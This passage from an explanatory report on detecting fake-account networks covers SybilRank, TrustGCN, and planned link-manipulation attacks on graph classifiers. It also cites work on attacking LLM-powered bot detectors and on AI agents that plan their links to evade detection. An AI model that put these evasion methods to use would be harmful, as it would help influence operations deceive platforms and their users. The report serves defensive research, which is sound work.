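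By this calculation, the guarantee depends heavily on the operator being unable to identify the seeds. SybilRank makes it fairly easy to keep them hidden, because any genuine account can serve as a seed and the platform can draw new ones for every run. If an operator has 1,000 attack edges among 10 million users, the chance that any of them touches one of 100 freshly drawn seeds is about 1%. An operator with a million attack edges would touch about ten seeds by chance, so refreshing the seeds protects best against small operations. Cao and colleagues expected Tuenti to rerun SybilRank regularly, for example every month, which would let it draw new seeds each time.

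Seeds that spread suspicion are harder to keep secret, because an operator whose account is suspended learns that the platform knows about it and can cut its ties to the operator's other accounts. Investigators can avoid this by mapping the network around a known fake before it is suspended, but the account then stays active for longer.

### Innocent neighbours of a known fake

Suspicion can harm real people whom the fakes befriend, and an operator could cause this deliberately, either to hide its own accounts among many suspects or to discredit somebody. In the eight-account graph, a to d are fake, u to x are real, and a is the known fake. Suppose that v and w also accept friend requests from a. Those two links are enough to rank the real account u above the fake d. After two steps of a walk from a, u has 0.0375 suspicion per link and d has 0.0333. The real account x ties with d, although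 x has no link to any fake.

Using good and bad seeds together restores the correct ranking. If the investigator also knows that x is genuine, SybilWalk's scores settle at 0.63 for a, 0.61 for b and c, and 0.58 for d. The real users all score lower, at 0.50 for v and w (just under the cut-off), 0.49 for u and 0.37 for x.

The direction of links also gives some protection in CIA, because a known fake passes suspicion only to the accounts that follow it. A graph of replies or mentions would not give this protection if the investigator ignored direction, because anyone can reply to or mention anyone.

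CIA's wording weights reduce the harm further if the genuine followers write differently from the fakes. Yang and colleagues measured follow-backs to explain how spammers gain followers. They did not test deliberate poisoning, so it is unclear from their data how well these protections would work against someone trying to incriminate others.

### Behaviour that varies or imitates

Attributes can fail in two ways. If the operator varies its accounts' wording and timing, the classifier misses more fakes and a1 falls. If the accounts imitate a real community, a classifier trained on them starts to flag that community too, and a0 falls among the people the fakes are linked to. The second failure is much worse for the F1 guarantee when r is low.

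| r | a1 = 0.9, a0 = 0.95 | a1 falls to 0.6 | a0 falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

At r = 0.1, the guarantee falls by only seven points if the classifier misses four fakes in ten, but by 40 points if it wrongly flags a fifth of the fakes' genuine contacts. Wrong flags lower the guarantee more because each one lets suspicion spread outside the group, while a missed fake removes one account from the answer.

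The investigator has some control over this, because most classifiers produce a score and the investigator can choose the cut-off. When fakes imitate a real community, a stricter cut-off lowers a1 but keeps a0 high, which is usually the better choice for a group with many outside links. The cut-off can't be too strict, because the theorem assumes that the classifier recognises at least half the members. If the imitation is so good that no cut-off can recognise half the members without also flagging the real community, behaviour no longer helps and the investigator has to rely on links alone.

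Adversaries can now attack language models as well as use them for imitation, because some detectors rely on them to judge accounts. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes two attacks that exploit weaknesses in how these detectors read meaning and context, reducing their accuracy by up to 48%. A defence called LSABRE, which combines several language models, kept 86% accuracy even under strong attacks that adapted to it. Where fakes are rare, a detector with that accuracy would still need a random walk or a similarity network to narrow down the candidates first.

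### Attacks on graph classifiers

An operator can choose which links to change by solving an optimisation problem. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, describe an attack that looks for the easiest set of link additions and deletions that makes a detector miss a chosen group of fake accounts. The detector uses the same kind of rule as SybilSCAR.

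Wang and Gong chose 100 fakes at random in each of four networks. The detector caught all of these fakes before the attack, which could change at most 20 links per fake. Wang and Gong compared the planned attack with a crude one that deletes links to other fakes and then adds links to random genuine users. Since links to genuine users are harder to get, they also ran a version that weighted links by difficulty. A link between two fakes counted as 1, a link to one of 100 genuine accounts that the operator had hijacked counted as 10, and a link to any other genuine user counted as 100.

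| Network | Missed after crude changes | Missed after planned changes, equal costs | Missed after planned changes, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 39% | 78% | 60% |
| Enron | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| Epinions | 73% | 98% | 92% |
| Twitter | 40% | 85% | 82% |

The totals that Wang and Gong report for the last column put an upper limit on how many genuine friends the attack needed. On Twitter it changed 1,855 links at a total cost of 26,550, so at most 249 of the changes can have cost 100. That is fewer than three ordinary genuine users per fake on average, and the same is true on the other networks. The socialbots on Facebook averaged 30 genuine friends each. Wang and Gong stress that the costs of 1, 10 and 100 are arbitrary, and the operator also needs 100 hijacked accounts. But the experiment suggests that a few well-chosen genuine contacts can do what a larger number of random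 ones cannot.

Keeping the detector's details secret gave little protection. On the Epinions network, the attack worked almost as well when the operator knew only 20% of the genuine accounts and the links among them. It also worked when the operator guessed the detector's settings or trained on a substitute set of labelled accounts. Refreshing the seeds, which helps SybilRank against targeted links, would therefore help much less here. Targeted links harm SybilRank by placing fakes close to particular seeds, whereas this attack changes each fake's own neighbourhood, which matters whichever accounts the investigator has labelled.

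The attack also worked against methods it was not designed for, including random walks, a method that learns the weight of each link, and several graph neural networks. Nettack, a specialised attack, did better against the standard graph neural network but much worse against methods that spread scores. So an operator who does not know which kind of detector a platform uses loses some effectiveness, and a platform gains something by running several kinds. The attack was least effective on the Facebook network because its accounts have the most links on average, so 20 changes affect a smaller part of each neighbourhood.

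These results apply to 100 chosen accounts, and the attack may use the operator's other fake accounts to support them. Wang and Gong measured how many of the 100 the detector missed but not what happened to the supporting accounts, so a platform might still find the operation through those.

### Refused requests as evidence

Graph neural networks are vulnerable because they use data from an account's neighbours, many of which an operator can control. *TrustGCN* (Sun, Yang and Dai, 2020) showed this on 2.2 million accepted and 0.4 million refused friend requests among about 60,000 RenRen accounts at Peking University. RenRen had identified 5,500 of the accounts as fake, and the detector trained on labels for 5% of the accounts.

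Three simulated attacks sharply reduced the detector's accuracy. In the first, fakes accepted one another's requests. In the second, they refused requests from other fakes to look selective. In the third, they exchanged requests with compromised real users. The third attack did the most damage, even though few users were compromised. One such user can appear in the neighbourhoods of many fakes at once.

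The TrustGCN defence first spreads trust from known genuine accounts for four rounds, much as SybilRank does, but it also uses refused requests. Trust that crosses a refused request permanently becomes distrust. The neural network then weights each neighbour by its trust minus its distrust, so a fake account's partners count for little or even against it.

The acceptance rates from the earlier RenRen study, 26% for fakes and 79% for genuine users, show why refusals are useful. If an account's requests all went to equally trusted people, the balance of trust and distrust from them would be 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48 for a typical fake and 0.79 − 0.21 = +0.58 for a genuine user. A fake can't change how real people respond to it by adding links to other fakes. If distrust is permanent, a refusal from a distrusted account doesn't restore anybody's trust, so fakes also can't regain trust by refusing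 one another.

TrustGCN resisted all three attacks better than the ordinary network. It lost a little accuracy when fakes accepted one another's requests, because some fakes had not yet sent requests to any real users and so had no refusals against them. Sun and colleagues argue that such accounts can do no harm until they become active. This argument is reasonable for spammers, but less so for fakes that an operator is keeping in reserve for an election.

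Refusals are weaker evidence if the fakes choose recipients well. For the Facebook socialbots, the balance would have been −0.61 with strangers and +0.09 with friends of friends, though even the higher figure is far below a genuine user's. Platforms like X, where links need no consent, have no refusals to count and would need a substitute, such as how rarely an account's replies get an answer.

### What evasion costs, and whether AI makes it cheaper

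Defenders often reply that an operator can evade these methods only by giving up what makes the network useful. The argument is strong for links inside the group. The Doppelgänger amplifiers could not have quoted the personas' posts without creating a dense graph of quotations. According to Yang and colleagues, a Twitter account that had followed 2,000 people could follow more only in proportion to its own followers, so spammers who followed one another could reach more people. About 80% of the 90 best-connected spammers in their study shared more than 40% of their followers with the other spammers they followed, which suggests that they were also finding receptive people through one another.

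The Facebook experiment gives a rough idea of how much protection operators lose when they drop the links between their own accounts. In a pilot, 15 bots had no links to one another and posted no status updates, and Facebook blocked 93% of them. In the main experiment, where the bots had both, it blocked 20%. Boshmaf and colleagues changed both things at once, so we can't tell how much protection came from the links, and the pilot was small. Still, real people do seem more likely to report an account with no friends and no posts. An operator who drops the links has to find another way to make new accounts look established.

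The argument fails for links to genuine users, because an influence operation exists to reach them. These links carry its message, and they also raise the number of attack edges, lower r and move its accounts up SybilRank's ranking. A random walk most easily finds an operation whose only audience is its own members, which is the kind that matters least. RenRen's spammers lost nothing by befriending only real people, and an agent that comments on strangers' posts doesn't need links to its teammates either.

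Changing behaviour to avoid detection slows a campaign down. The simulated Telegram channels had to cut their output from four claims a day to one before detection by similarity of meaning became unreliable. That might be too slow for a campaign about next week's vote, but it hardly matters to one that wants to shift opinion over years.

AI agents make some of these changes easier than others. They make it easy to give every account its own voice, schedule and interests, which lowers a1. They also seem to make realistic link patterns easier to produce. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, agents that took the structure of a human network into account reduced the F1 of graph neural networks to between 60% and 70%, compared with 85% to 95% on older datasets. The paper also reports that with Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, detection accuracy was 62%, compared with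 81% and 73% on two earlier simulations whose agents did not plan their links. The detectors were trained on older bots, so part of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar data. They also judged accounts one at a time, without starting from known members of the network.

AI may help adversaries get links to genuine users less than one would expect, because simple scripts were already getting them in 2011. A language model can hold a conversation that a script couldn't, which should help with people who check before accepting. But IntelEye's co-founder reports little success, and most of the accounts the firm bought did not work. Agents still need accounts that survive, and those need age, addresses and devices, which a language model can't supply.

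AI could make it easier for an influence campaign to do without links among its own accounts. A thousand people paid to promote a candidate have to see one another's posts, or at least a common plan, to stay on message, whereas a controller can brief a thousand agents privately. The agents that Orlando and colleagues simulated had no reason to hide their links to one another. An experiment that told the agents to avoid one another would settle the question if it measured both how much reach the campaign lost and how well a walk over shared targets, starting from a few known members, still found the rest.
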